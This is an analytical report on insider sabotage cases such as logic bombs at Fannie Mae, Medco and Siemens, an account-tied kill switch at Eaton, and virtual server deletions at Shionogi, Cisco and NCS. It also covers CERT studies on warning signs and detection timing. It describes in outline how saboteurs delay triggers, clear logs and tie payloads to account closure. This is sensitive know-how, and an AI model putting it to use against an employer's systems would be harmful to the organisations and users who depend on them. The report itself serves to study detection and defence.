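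Makwana pleaded not guilty on 30 January 2009, the day before the bomb would have gone off. A jury convicted him in October 2010, and in December the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and three years of supervision. Lloyd had received the same prison term for a bomb that cost Omega more than $10 million. Makwana argued on appeal that he had never put Fannie Mae in serious danger, because the script never ran. In *United States v. Rajendrasinh Makwana* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that a "non-illusory" risk of losing all the data was enough, and upheld the conviction and sentence.

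Sources differ on how many servers the network had. Nye gives about 4,000, while *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, gives "almost 5,000". Neither explains its count. The later figure may come from evidence at the trial, or one count may include machines that the other left out.

The figures for the damage are even less certain, since they describe something that didn't happen. Fannie Mae's engineers expected a loss of millions of dollars and at least a week with operations reduced or shut down. Schneier thought millions sounded low. By sentencing, the government was forecasting a halt of at least one day and $47.7 million in lost revenue, though the appeals court noted that the trial judge had not adopted this as a finding. Neither estimate allows for the possibility of a bug. The only cost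 in the affidavit that Fannie Mae actually paid was for the search and clean-up, which Nye puts at more than $5,000, the minimum the law required for the charge.

### Why wait 99 days?

Once his files were in place, Makwana could have run the script by hand before he returned the laptop. He scheduled it for 99 days later instead, which gave Fannie Mae that time to find it.

Makwana probably delayed the script to separate the damage from his dismissal. If thousands of servers had gone blank on the afternoon of 24 October, the company would first have asked whom it had just fired, and he would still have been in the building. By the end of January, other people would have left too, and memories of one contractor would have faded. The delay would also have given him an alibi, which is another likely reason for it. On 31 January he would have had no laptop, badge or account, and could have been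 anywhere. The command to clear the logs fits both motives, because it would have removed the record that tied the code to his last afternoon. These motives are inferred from how the script worked and do not come from Makwana himself.

Lin's delay is harder to explain. According to The Register's *Sysadmin jailed for 30 months over failed logic bomb* (2008), he set the bomb for a date after his expected departure, which would make it revenge in case Medco laid him off. But he still had a job on 7 October 2003, and instead of removing the bomb then, he repaired it a year later. The date was also a poor choice for someone who wanted an alibi, because it was his birthday and an investigator who found the code could have easily linked it to him.

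While a logic bomb lies dormant, a colleague may find it by opening the file, or disable it by rewriting the script that carries it or moving the work to another server. A saboteur who still works at the company can repair the bomb, but somebody might notice each repair. After leaving, the saboteur has to hope that no change to the network disables it.

| | Medco | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | not known; code in place by 2 or 3 October 2003 | 97 minutes of recorded activity, perhaps some earlier planning |
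| Planned dormancy | 204 days, then 213 days after the repair | 99 days |
| Discovery after planting | 457 days | 5 days |
| Time left before the trigger date | 112 days | 94 days |
| What led to the discovery | a search for the cause of a system error | an engineer scrolled down |

The Medco figures count from 2 October. In both cases the defenders had months left when they found the code, and they disarmed it quickly. At Fannie Mae, detection took five days and the response less than one, out of a 99-day window. Once the payload had started, the alert block alone would have used up an hour. Nearly all the time in which anyone could have saved the data came before the first destructive command.

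### How much a lucky find proves

Schneier called the discovery at Fannie Mae "pure luck", and Nye's account supports him. No procedure required SK to read to the bottom of the file, and another engineer, or SK on a busier day, might have closed it after the last familiar line.

The four bombs at Omega, UBS, Medco and Fannie Mae allow a crude estimate of how much such luck is worth. They were in place for at least 161, at least 10, 457 and 5 days respectively, which makes 633 days and two discoveries. If the chance of discovery had been the same on each of those days, a bomb with 99 days to wait would have had roughly a one in four chance of being found in time:

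$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{633}\right)^{99} \approx 27\%$$

Without Fannie Mae, there is one discovery in 628 days, and the result drops to 15%. The result would have nearly halved if one engineer had not scrolled down, so it is no basis for a security policy. The sample also omits bombs that never worked and were never found, which makes discovery look more likely than it is. Companies may also find bombs and delete them without calling the police, and omitting those cases has the opposite effect.

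Organisations can also look for malicious code on purpose, whereas the estimate treats discovery as a matter of chance. *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008), the first report in a CERT series of that name, covers 15 insider cases that involved programming, including one that matches Medco. The researchers concluded that in all 15 cases the organisation might have detected the insider's changes before the code was deployed if it had had controls to pick up unauthorised modifications. Some of the organisations already had software that logged every change, but either it let people release code without a second person's approval or nobody read the logs.

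The caution in "might have" is justified, because an administrator with root access can sometimes switch off the control or approve his own change. Schneier supposed that having a second person check every change would be prohibitively expensive. Comparing files automatically is much cheaper, since a person has to look only at what differs. Fannie Mae already had copies of its development server from 21 and 25 October, which investigators later used as evidence. A program that compared them on the 25th would have listed the new folder four days before SK scrolled down, although somebody would still have had to read the list.

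## 2005 to 2013: what studies of insider sabotage measured about timing

Four logic bombs are too few to show how much warning employers usually get. Between 2005 and 2013, researchers at CERT studied larger collections of cases, at first with the US Secret Service. They found that most saboteurs had worried someone at work beforehand, but in most cases nobody could have seen a malicious act even one day before the damage.

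### 49 acts of sabotage

Keeney and colleagues searched news and court databases and the Secret Service's computer fraud investigations. They kept 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage an American organisation in a critical sector, such as banking or telecommunications, or to harm a particular person. Other reports covered crimes committed mainly for money. For each incident, they worked backwards from the first damage to the moment the insider had the idea, using case files and interviews to answer several hundred questions.

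| What the researchers looked for | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A specific event, or a series of them, set off the attack | 92% |
| The insider already held a grievance | 85% |
| Someone had noticed worrying or inappropriate behaviour | 80% |
| The insider planned the attack | 62% |
| The insider took visible steps to prepare, such as stealing backups | 47% |
| Another person knew something of the plans or activities | 31% |
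| The insider made technical preparations, such as testing a logic bomb or installing a backdoor | 27% |

Each percentage excludes cases with no information on that point. The most common event was the end of the insider's job (47%), followed by a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). The worrying behaviour included lateness, arguments and poor work. This behaviour was about three times as common as technical preparation, the only sign in the table that someone could find by inspecting the computers.

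Some warnings were explicit but reached only a colleague. One dismissed network manager, furious that the company had stopped his severance cheque, phoned a former coworker and said he had backdoors and would use them to take the network down. He then made a server fail, which halted the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. The coworker first mentioned the call in a telephone conference with the researchers, which was how a company vice president learned of it. In terms of the condition $D + R < W$, the detection delay was close to zero, but the response never began.

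Keeney and colleagues found that 39% of the insiders used at least one relatively sophisticated method. These methods included scripts and programs, but also scanning a network or faking an address, so at most 39% used automated code. The study gives no separate figure for logic bombs. The other 61% relied on ordinary commands, information they obtained from other people, or poor physical security.

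Most attacks were detected through the damage they caused. An irregularity in the data or system revealed 63% of the attacks and a system failure revealed 42%, including 10% revealed by both, for a total of 95%. In one case, even a quick reaction made things worse. A computer technician replaced the programs on five customers' systems with versions that wouldn't run and planted a virus that took effect when a machine restarted. The next morning, the customers found that the program didn't work, rebooted, and lost it completely.

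These percentages show how often each sign occurred but not how long before the attack it appeared. A grievance could be a week old or two years old.

### Less than a day of warning

CERT researchers built timelines to measure the intervals. *Chronological Examination of Insider Threat Sabotage* (Claycomb, Huth and colleagues, 2012) reported preliminary observations. *A Method For Characterizing Sociotechnical Events Related to Insider Threat Sabotage* (Claycomb and Huth, 2013) covered how to describe the events on such a timeline, which involve people as well as machines.

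In their 2013 study of indicators, Claycomb and colleagues separated the moment of damage, which they call zero hour, from earlier malicious acts that made the attack possible but did no harm themselves. Installing a backdoor would be one such act.

In nearly 71% of the cases, there was either no observable malicious act before the attack or one that came less than a day before it. An inspection at a random time each week would find few of these, because it has at most a one in seven chance of catching a sign that is visible for a day or less.

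The researchers looked for events common to many insiders that might show sabotage was imminent. In most of these cases, no such malicious act occurred a day or more before the attack. The events they found before attacks were mostly behavioural, especially early in the timelines. Nearly a third of the technical ones involved installing software, which administrators do routinely.

The logic bombs at Omega and Fannie Mae don't fit this pattern, because the code was in place for days or months. On this evidence, a bomb planted long before its trigger date may be easier to stop than an improvised manual attack, even though its payload runs faster.

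### When insiders who write code attack

Collins and colleagues also studied 49 cases, but theirs covered any insider crime that involved programming. Of the 47 insiders whose employment status was known, 34 (72%) still worked for the victim, compared with 41% in the Secret Service study. Of the 30 attacks with a known time, 18 (60%) took place entirely during working hours, compared with 42% in the earlier study.

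This collection may not show that insiders who write code attack during working hours, because it includes fraud and theft of trade secrets, which are easier for someone who still has the job. The "time of attack" is also ambiguous for a logic bomb, since months can pass between planting it and the first deletion.

The smaller 2008 collection by Cappelli, Caron and colleagues counts logic bombs separately, and six of its 15 programming cases used them. One contractor hid his in a script that normally archived log files once they reached a certain size, so that the script would delete the organisation's files instead. Even he couldn't have known in advance the exact date this would happen.

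In another case, a contractor learned that his client would give the work to a different firm, and planted logic bombs on five servers to go off after he left. Three servers went offline, but the system administrator found the code and stopped it on the other two. Presumably the triggers did not all fire at once, which gave the administrator time that nobody had at UBS PaineWebber, where the bombs went off together.

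### Four countermeasures, 46 cases

Flynn and colleagues described four countermeasures, which they called mitigation patterns. They counted how many attacks in 46 sabotage cases from CERT's collection were of the kind each countermeasure is meant to stop.

- **Restrict and monitor remote work outside a person's usual hours.** Nine of the 17 attacks with enough information were both remote and outside those hours.
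- **Monitor more closely around a negative event at work.** The researchers tested this only for the end of a job and for notice of resignation.
- **Block remote logins to an account from a computer that doesn't belong to its owner.** Four insiders had logged in remotely as a colleague, two of them from a computer that was not the colleague's.
- **Close every way in when someone leaves.** In 17 of 27 cases the insider got in after leaving.

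Fully revoking an employee's access includes ending any open connections. A company in the Secret Service study disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him, but he had logged in from home earlier that week and never disconnected. He went home, found the connection still working and deleted critical files. The company lost more than four hours of production.

For closer monitoring around a departure, the spread of dates matters most. A chart by Flynn and colleagues gives the interval between the end of the job and the start of the attack in 28 cases:

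| Start of the attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| More than 50 days before departure | 2 |
| 1 to 50 days before | 3 |
| Day of departure | 8 |
| 1 to 14 days after | 3 |
| 15 to 49 days after | 5 |
| 50 to 99 days after | 4 |
| 100 days or more after | 3 |

The attacks ranged from more than 200 days before departure to more than 200 days after, though all but two fell within 141 days of it. The researchers write that the majority took place on the day of departure, but only eight of 28 did. Their figure of 57% for attacks within 60 days of departure or notice also looks too low, since the chart shows at least 19 of 28, or 68%, within 50 days. The 16 attacks on the day of departure or in the 49 days after it make up 57% of the total, so the researchers may have left out the three attacks shortly before departure.

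Monitoring that began 60 days before Omega dismissed Lloyd would have missed the first two versions of his bomb but covered the test on 30 May, which matched the final code. To start monitoring then, Omega would have had to know two months ahead that it would fire him. For the eight attacks on the day of departure, the order in which the employer breaks the news and closes the account is what matters, as at Fannie Mae.

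This evidence is rarely more precise than a date. The time of day was known in only seven of the 46 cases, four of them between 6 p.m. and midnight. Nobody can tell from this whether a response within ten minutes would have prevented any damage.

Flynn and colleagues called their results "supporting but inconclusive". As far as they knew, no organisation had tried any of the four countermeasures, so their numbers measure how often there was something to catch but not how often closer monitoring would have caught it. Four people had entered the case details into a spreadsheet, and the researchers had not yet shown that these coders agreed closely enough.

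They also warned that a countermeasure can cost more than the sabotage it prevents. The average loss was $278,000 across all cases but only $18,500 for those that matched the monitoring around departures. A few large losses can distort averages like these. The losses in the 33 cases with a known cost come to about $9.2 million, less than Omega alone said it had lost. Either the sample didn't include Omega or it used a much lower figure for the damage.

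### Attacks that never reach a court

All these collections consist of attacks that somebody discovered and traced to a person, and most of them ended in court. Prosecutors charged 90% of the insiders in the Secret Service study. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers only American incidents with public information, and leaves out those that ended in a dismissal or an out-of-court settlement. Researchers also exclude some of the cases they collect. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) analysed 190 of about 250 cases, because the rest had too little information or were still before the courts.

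Keeney and colleagues list several reasons companies don't report attacks, including damage too small to prosecute, a lack of evidence and the fear of bad publicity. Some victims don't know that an insider was responsible. In a 2004 survey they cite of 500 security and law enforcement executives, 30% of respondents couldn't say whether the previous year's electronic crimes came from inside or outside.

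This selection affects the timing data because it probably underrepresents bombs that someone finds early. The Secret Service study sorts all 49 incidents by the year of first damage, and a bomb that a colleague disarms in time has no such year. The study therefore cannot show how often defenders stop a bomb before it does damage, and it makes their position look worse than it is.

The selection may also exaggerate how closely attacks follow a departure. When files disappear on the afternoon of a dismissal, the company knows whom to suspect. If they disappear eight months later and the logs are gone too, the case is much less likely to end in a conviction and therefore to enter the database.

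### How many loyal employees show the same signs?

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among saboteurs than among everyone else. Flynn and colleagues give the example of previous arrests, which don't meet this condition. In an earlier analysis of CERT's cases, 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, but about 30% of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23. The researchers had not collected a similar comparison for their own data.

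Even a sign that does separate the two groups can be nearly useless when sabotage is rare. Let $S$ mean that an employee is a saboteur, $L$ that the employee is loyal, and $B$ that someone has noticed worrying behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(S \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(B \mid S)\,P(S) + P(B \mid L)\,P(L)}.$$

In the Secret Service study, 80% of saboteurs had been noticeably late, quarrelsome or bad at their work, so $P(B \mid S)$ is 80%. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur and that 10% of loyal staff behave the same way. Both numbers are invented, and the real figure for loyal staff is probably higher. About 0.08% of the employees who behave this way, or one in 1,250, would then be saboteurs. They would be eight times as likely to be saboteurs as the average employee, but an employer that suspected all of them would be wrong about nearly every one.

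Researchers now sometimes invent the loyal period too. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether language models can detect insider threats, uses fictional employees who behave normally until a set day. One of them, Jax, starts copying data and working at unusual hours on day 18, while his chat messages stay deliberately neutral. The days before that are a clean baseline, so a tester can count false alarms exactly. But the designers decided what normal behaviour looks like, so an employer can't use the benchmark to learn how many real, loyal employees argue with their managers. The behaviours listed for its three culprits also don't include destroying data.

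Departures are easier to judge, because every employer knows how many people leave. If a company with 10,000 employees loses 1,000 a year and watches each of them from 60 days before departure to 60 days after, it has about 330 people to watch on an average day. In the data from Flynn and colleagues, at least 68% of the attacks with known dates fell within that period. Even if none of the 18 cases without a usable date did, the share would be 41%. Watching departures is far better than following up every quarrel, but this comparison depends on the same mostly prosecuted cases, and the employer often learns of a resignation only on the day it happens.

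## 2011 to 2023: mass deletion of virtual servers and a trigger tied to dismissal

Roger Duronio had to send eight commands to each of about a thousand computers at UBS PaineWebber before his logic bomb could delete anything. By 2011 some administrators could delete most of a company's servers from a single program, without planting code on any of them. Three people deleted servers this way at Shionogi, Cisco and NCS, each several months after leaving the company.

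### One account, hundreds of servers

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. It has its own operating system, disk and network address, but it shares a physical machine, called the host, with other virtual machines. Its disk is usually stored as one or more large files. An administrator can destroy the virtual machine by deleting those files, without logging in to it or knowing any of its passwords.

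Administrators manage virtual machines through a console, a program that lists them all and has commands to create, start, stop and delete them. Companies that rent virtual machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon use the provider's console. Scripts can send the same commands if they present an access key, a secret string that works like a password.

Engineers routinely create virtual machines for a test or a busy week and delete them afterwards, so an alarm on every deletion would go off all day. An alarm for an unusual number of deletions makes more sense, but it goes off only after some servers have been deleted.

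A console also speeds up manual deletion, because selecting a server from a list and confirming takes only a few seconds. Consoles can also control user accounts. According to the US Department of Justice, an IT contractor whose firm had fired him three months earlier broke into the server of a company in Carlsbad, California, in August 2018 and deleted over 1,200 of its 1,500 Microsoft user accounts. Most employees lost their email, calendars and documents, and the company shut down for two days.

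### Shionogi: 88 servers from a McDonald's

Jason Cornish worked in IT at the American subsidiary of Shionogi, a Japanese drug company. He resigned in July 2010 after a dispute with a manager but stayed on for two months as a consultant. In September the company laid off Cornish and others. IT World Canada's *Fired IT staff created virtual chaos at pharma company* reports that the company did a bad job of revoking their passwords. The company also fired Cornish's friend and former boss, who had allegedly refused to hand over network passwords.

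IEEE Spectrum's *Former Shionogi IT Employee Pleads Guilty to the Destructive Hacking*, which draws on the court documents, dates the first break-in to about 1 October. eWeek reports more than 20 attempts to get in. On 13 January 2011 Cornish secretly installed vSphere, VMware's console for virtual machines, on a Shionogi server, where it stayed for three weeks. flyingpenguin's *Shionogi vSphere Breach*, a blog post, quotes the criminal complaint, in which company officials said there was "no legitimate business reason" for the program to be there.

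Early on 3 February Cornish connected to the wifi at a McDonald's in Smyrna, Georgia, and logged in to Shionogi's network through an old account. The Register's *IT admin cops to crippling ex-employer's network* (2011) reports that he then deleted the contents of 15 hosts, the equivalent of 88 servers. For several days Shionogi's staff couldn't ship products, write cheques or use email. Security Magazine puts the cost at $800,000. Cornish had bought something at the restaurant with his credit card minutes before the attack, which helped the FBI place him there.

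Cornish apparently did all of this by hand. SC Media describes him deleting the contents of one host after another, while IT World Canada says he deleted the 88 servers one by one. If each deletion took a minute, the first method would have taken 15 minutes and the second nearly an hour and a half. Either way, anyone watching would have had time to save some of the servers.

### Cisco: 456 virtual machines

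Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh worked on automation and other tasks in a platform team at the network company Cisco until he resigned in about April 2018. According to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*, the job had given him access to the rented Amazon servers that ran WebEx Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging application. On 24 September 2018 he used his access key to get back in, and code he ran from his own Google cloud account deleted 456 virtual machines.

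More than 16,000 WebEx Teams accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. The US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network* reports that Cisco spent about $1.4 million in employee time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. Ramesh also had to pay a $15,000 fine.

He pleaded guilty to intentional access and reckless damage. In the plea agreement, he admitted consciously disregarding a substantial risk of harming Cisco, which is a weaker admission than saying he meant to delete the machines. His motive and how long the deletion took remain unclear. At one machine a second, the code would have needed 7 minutes and 36 seconds, less than the 9 minutes and 10 seconds a defender takes to react in Schwartau's example. It may have been much faster, because a single request to Amazon's system can name many machines.

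### NCS: a script tested in advance

Kandula Nagaraju belonged to a team of 20 at NCS, an IT company in Singapore. The team ran about 180 virtual servers on which NCS tested new software before launch. NCS fired him in October 2022 for poor performance, and he finished work in mid-November. The Tatva's *Indian techie jailed in Singapore for hacking ex-employer's servers* reports that his administrator login still worked after he left and that he used it several times between 6 and 17 January 2023.

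On his visits before March, Nagaraju wrote scripts to test whether he could delete the servers with them. The Indian news outlet Udayavani reports that he returned 13 times in March, and on the 18th and 19th he ran a script that deleted all 180 servers, one at a time. The next day his former colleagues couldn't reach the system and tried to fix it before they discovered that the servers no longer existed.

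The 18th was a Saturday. The script could have run for most of the weekend, at up to 16 minutes per server, or for only a few minutes around midnight. It deleted the servers one at a time, so if an alarm had gone off after the tenth deletion, someone on duty could have cut off the account and saved as many as 170 of them. The servers held no sensitive information, but NCS put its loss at S$918,000. A court sentenced Nagaraju to two years and eight months in prison, according to Information Age's *Fired IT worker jailed for deleting servers*.

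### What there was to notice

| | Shionogi, 2011 | Cisco, 2018 | NCS, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | old account | access key | administrator login |
| Servers deleted | 88, on 15 hosts | 456 | about 180 |
| Method | by hand in a console | code run from another cloud service | script, one server at a time |
| Time since departure | over four months | about five months | about four months |
| Execution | not published | not published | within two days |
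| Repair | several days | up to two weeks | not published |
| Earlier technical sign | console installed 21 days before | none reported | first unauthorised login 71 days before |

Searching the servers for hidden code would have exposed the UBS bomb but would have found nothing on the virtual machines in these cases. Shionogi had an unexplained console on one server, and NCS had test scripts, but the logins were the most useful signs. An employer watching its current staff has to guess which of many ordinary logins might lead to sabotage, but a single login by someone who left months ago is enough to justify locking the account and asking questions.

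This requires a log that identifies the person. Ramesh used his own key and Nagaraju used an administrator login he already knew, but Cornish installed the console through an account called CVAULT, which doesn't sound like a personal account. If several people shared it, its logins might have looked normal. The address they came from would have been a better clue, since Cornish installed the console from his home network.

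All three companies could have prevented the deletions by closing accounts and revoking keys on time, as Fannie Mae could have done with Makwana's access. At the manufacturer Eaton, however, closing an account set off the attack.

### Eaton: crashes that looked like a bug

Davis Lu was hired as a software developer in November 2007. The official accounts of his case don't name his employer, but Greig, in *Chinese national who sabotaged Ohio company's systems handed four-year jail stint*, identifies it from local reporting as Eaton, a power management company based in Beachwood, Ohio. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced Lu's responsibilities and his access to the company's systems. Prosecutors said he then began to sabotage them.

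Around 4 August 2019, production servers crashed and employees couldn't access them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, Eaton investigated and found unauthorised code that had put a server into an infinite loop. It also found code that deleted colleagues' user profile files, which kept those colleagues out of one of the company's applications.

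The loop in Lu's code exhausted the server's threads by starting new ones without ending the old ones. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others, and a Java server typically uses one for each request it is handling. Every thread takes up memory, and the operating system limits how many can exist at once. When the server could start no more, it could not handle new requests, and it hung or crashed. A hypothetical server with room for 10,000 threads would fill up in 100 seconds if the loop started 100 a second.

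Honest programmers also forget to end threads, so the first crash would have looked like an ordinary bug. Restarting the server clears the threads but leaves the code that creates them, so the problem returns. In terms of the condition $D + R < W$, people notice the crash immediately but may take much longer to realise that someone caused it on purpose.

Eaton's engineers traced the code to a computer running it under Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*, which cites a court filing, reports that the server also held the kill switch and other malicious code. Lu had named one program "Hakai", Japanese for destruction, and another "HunShui", a Chinese word for sleep or lethargy.

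### A trigger tied to one account

Lu called the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft's central register of an organisation's users and computers, which Windows networks check when someone logs in. It marks each account as enabled or disabled. Once somebody disabled Lu's account, the kill switch locked out all users.

That happened on Monday 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. Two US Department of Justice accounts differ on Lu's employment status at the time. *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says the code went off when Eaton put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the prosecutors in Ohio, says the company had dismissed him and disabled his credentials.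 Both say his employment ended in October 2019, so he was probably on leave in September and formally left a month later. His employment status did not affect the trigger, because the code checked his account.

An insider who sets a logic bomb to go off on a fixed date has to guess the right date in advance. Yung-Hsun Lin chose his birthday for his bomb at Medco, wrongly expecting to have lost his job by then. A bomb tied to the insider's account goes off when the employer disables that account, so it can stay inactive for years and then run on the day of the dismissal without further action by the insider.

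This kind of trigger is also risky for the code's author, because it could go off while he still works there. A colleague might disable his account by mistake, or the company might suspend it during a routine check. Depending on how he wrote the code, a fault in the directory could also set it off. Everyone would then be looking at an account with his name on it. Lu's choice of name for the code made this worse.

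On the day Eaton told him to hand in the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data from it and ran a command that prevented forensic software from recovering the data. He also tried to delete Linux directories and two projects. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete large numbers of files quickly. He had less access after 2018, which may explain the search about privileges. On 7 October he admitted to investigators that he had created the code.

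The FBI arrested Lu in April 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025). A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. His lawyer said that Lu and his supporters believed in his innocence and planned to appeal. *Coder Gets 4 Years For 'Kill Switch' On Ex-Employer's System* (Varona, 2025) reports that Lu tried and failed to get a new trial. On 21 August 2025 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervision, and left the amount of restitution for later. Prosecutors put Eaton's losses from the crashes and the lockout at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

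### When closing the account does the damage

Closing a departing employee's access normally works well. A former employee named Stafford attacked his old company's files, but his later attempt to do more damage failed because the company had changed the password (US Department of Justice, 2020). Closing Lu's access did not offer the same protection because his code was already in his employer's systems.

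Eaton needed to deal with Lu's code before it disabled his account. Leaving the account open would have let him keep crashing the company's servers, as he had allegedly been doing for at least a month. The kill switch was on a server that only Lu could access, so disconnecting that server first would probably have prevented the lockout.

The lockout came 36 days after the crash in August. The published accounts don't make clear when the engineers searched Lu's server. If they had found the kill switch in August, they would surely have removed it before disabling his account, so they probably found it only after the lockout. But according to the indictment, the first malicious code was discovered before the request for his laptop, which suggests that Eaton suspected him by then.

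A company could also change the person's password, end any open connections and block new ones, but leave the account marked as enabled. This would have kept Lu out without setting off his trigger. Another saboteur could get around it with a trigger that checks the date of the last login or looks for a name on the payroll. Greg Olson found the Omega bomb's trigger date by changing the clock on a copy of the server. A company could test for an account trigger in a similar way, by disabling the account on a copy of the network and seeing what breaks. Few companies have the resources to do this whenever an administrator leaves.

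For most departures, closing the account immediately is the better choice. Shionogi, Cisco and NCS all lost virtual servers to people whose access still worked. Nobody knows how common triggers set off by closing an account are, but very few have appeared in court cases. The extra steps make sense when a company already has a reason to distrust the person's code, as Eaton did by August.

Even then, the lockout did less lasting harm than a deletion would have. Locked-out users' files still exist, and an engineer who can get in can remove the block and restore everyone's access. Getting in may be difficult, because a lockout of all users can include the engineers who would fix it.

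### Siemens: spreadsheets that failed on schedule

David Tinley's logic bombs caused small failures that he could charge his client to repair. Tinley, a contractor, provided software to the Siemens office in Monroeville, Pennsylvania, for nearly ten years. *Insider Logic Bombs* (Schneier, 2019) describes spreadsheets that Tinley built to manage equipment orders. They contained scripts that automatically updated them with current orders from other documents.

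The spreadsheets worked for years but began to malfunction around 2014 because Tinley had added code that made them fail after a certain date. My TechDecisions mentions minor problems like error messages and on-screen buttons that changed size, but Schneier writes that the files crashed. Siemens called Tinley each time, and he got the spreadsheet working again by moving the date further into the future.

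*Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in logic bomb case* (Signorini, 2019) gives an interval of about three months between failures, which would allow for up to nine. My TechDecisions reports that they came every few years, which fits much less well because the whole scheme lasted little more than two years, from 2014 until about 13 May 2016.

Tinley's code ran as automatically as Duronio's, and each failure presumably appeared as soon as the date had passed. But Tinley wanted Siemens to keep using the spreadsheets, so he had reason to keep the damage small and spread it out. A bomb that wiped the files would have brought him at most one repair job and would probably have led to an investigation.

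Siemens noticed every failure and called the man who had caused it. He controlled the password that protected the code, so nobody else could easily look at it. In May 2016 a spreadsheet failed while he was out of town and Siemens had an urgent order to place. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he gave the staff the password so they could fix it without him, and the scheme came to light.

At Medco, too, a colleague had found the bomb while looking into a system error, and at Eaton the crashes led engineers to Lu's server. In each case, someone other than the code's author investigated a malfunction. At Siemens, nobody else had done so for about two years, and asking a second programmer to do one of the repairs might have ended the scheme much earlier.

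Tinley pleaded guilty and paid Siemens $42,000 in restitution for the repair work. According to the US Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), he received six months in prison and a $7,500 fine. One reader of Schneier's post wondered why someone clever enough to plant the code hadn't made it look like a simple mistake. Another, commenting anonymously, claimed to have removed at least half a dozen similar "job security" bombs from working systems and said they were fairly common in the 1990s. If so, hardly any appear in the court cases, perhaps because a client who keeps paying for repairs doesn't know there is anything to report.

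## 2000 to 2022: slow sabotage by hand and fast damage by mistake

All the insiders described so far meant to do harm, and nearly all used code. Their cases therefore can't show whether defenders ran out of time because of the intent or the automation. Three cases from 2000 to 2022 separate the two. A man in Australia sabotaged a sewage system by hand over several weeks, while the companies Knight Capital and Atlassian each did enormous damage by mistake in under an hour.

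### Maroochy Shire: 46 drives with a radio

Vitek Boden supervised the installation of a radio-controlled sewage system in Maroochy Shire, a district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane. He worked for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. He then asked the local council for a job, and in January 2000 the council turned him down.

Each of the system's 142 pumping stations had a small computer that could start and stop the pumps, send alarms and exchange radio messages with the council's central computer. Boden had one of these computers in his car, with a two-way radio and a laptop that held the contractor's configuration program. He could give the small computer the address of any pumping station, and the rest of the system accepted its messages as genuine. Pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms didn't arrive, and the central computer lost contact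 with some of the stations.

Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, count at least 46 occasions, about six a week, between 28 February and 23 April 2000 when he drove around the district sending commands. They call him the "ultimate insider", although he never worked for the council. He is a borderline insider because he used stolen equipment rather than access that someone had forgotten to revoke. But witnesses at his trial thought the intruder knew the system better than the council's own technicians were likely to.

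A jury convicted him on 30 counts, 27 of them for misusing a computer, and he received two years in prison. The appeal court set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence unchanged, according to the case history on Queensland Judgments. Abrams and Weiss instead list the appeal as rejected.

### A pumping station that didn't exist

The faults began in late January, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Until then the system had never recorded more than three or four a day. The system was new, so the obvious explanation was a bad installation. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. The engineers could see that a pump had stopped but not which command had stopped it, because the system kept no log of its radio traffic.

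In early February Hunter Watertech installed a program that recorded every message. Its employee Mr Yager found that the messages causing trouble seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He concluded that another device was using the same address, so he changed the real station's number to 3, which meant that any later message from station 14 had to be false.

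On 16 March Yager exchanged messages with the false station and blocked it for a while. The intruder then briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network and came back as station 1, which a faulty pump controller would not do.

Tripcony, who was on the Maroochy side, gives a different account of the discovery in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*. In that account, an engineer was changing settings at about 11 one night and saw somebody change them back, again and again, for half an hour. Both stories may be true, and in both an engineer realised that a person was involved because the system reacted to what the engineer did.

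Boden kept coming back, which gave the engineers time to install a logger and set a trap with the station number. After a single evening of interference, they would probably have blamed the installation and moved on. The repeated attacks also helped to convict him. He argued that malfunctions or council staff could have caused some of the messages, but the times his laptop started up and shut down matched the times of the attacks in Yager's log.

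### Ten days' notice of the spill

The engineers knew about the attack before the worst spill but couldn't stop it. On 26 March, ten days after Yager's exchange with the false station, a pumping station overflowed. The central computer had lost control of parts of the system, and the workers the council sent to run the pumps by hand couldn't keep up. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped, roughly what the whole district produced in 33 minutes. It polluted more than 500 metres of drain and creek, reached the grounds of a hotel and killed marine life. The attacks cost the council A$176,000 and Hunter Watertech more than A$500,000.

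By Idaho National Laboratory's count, the first faults came 57 days before the sabotage was detected on 16 March and 67 days before the spill. Police arrested Boden 38 days after detection, so detection and response took 95 days in total, too long to prevent the spill. The convictions cover only acts from about 28 February, so somebody or something else may have caused the earliest faults. If Boden started on that date, detection took 17 days and the spill came after 27, so the 55 days for detection and response were still too long.

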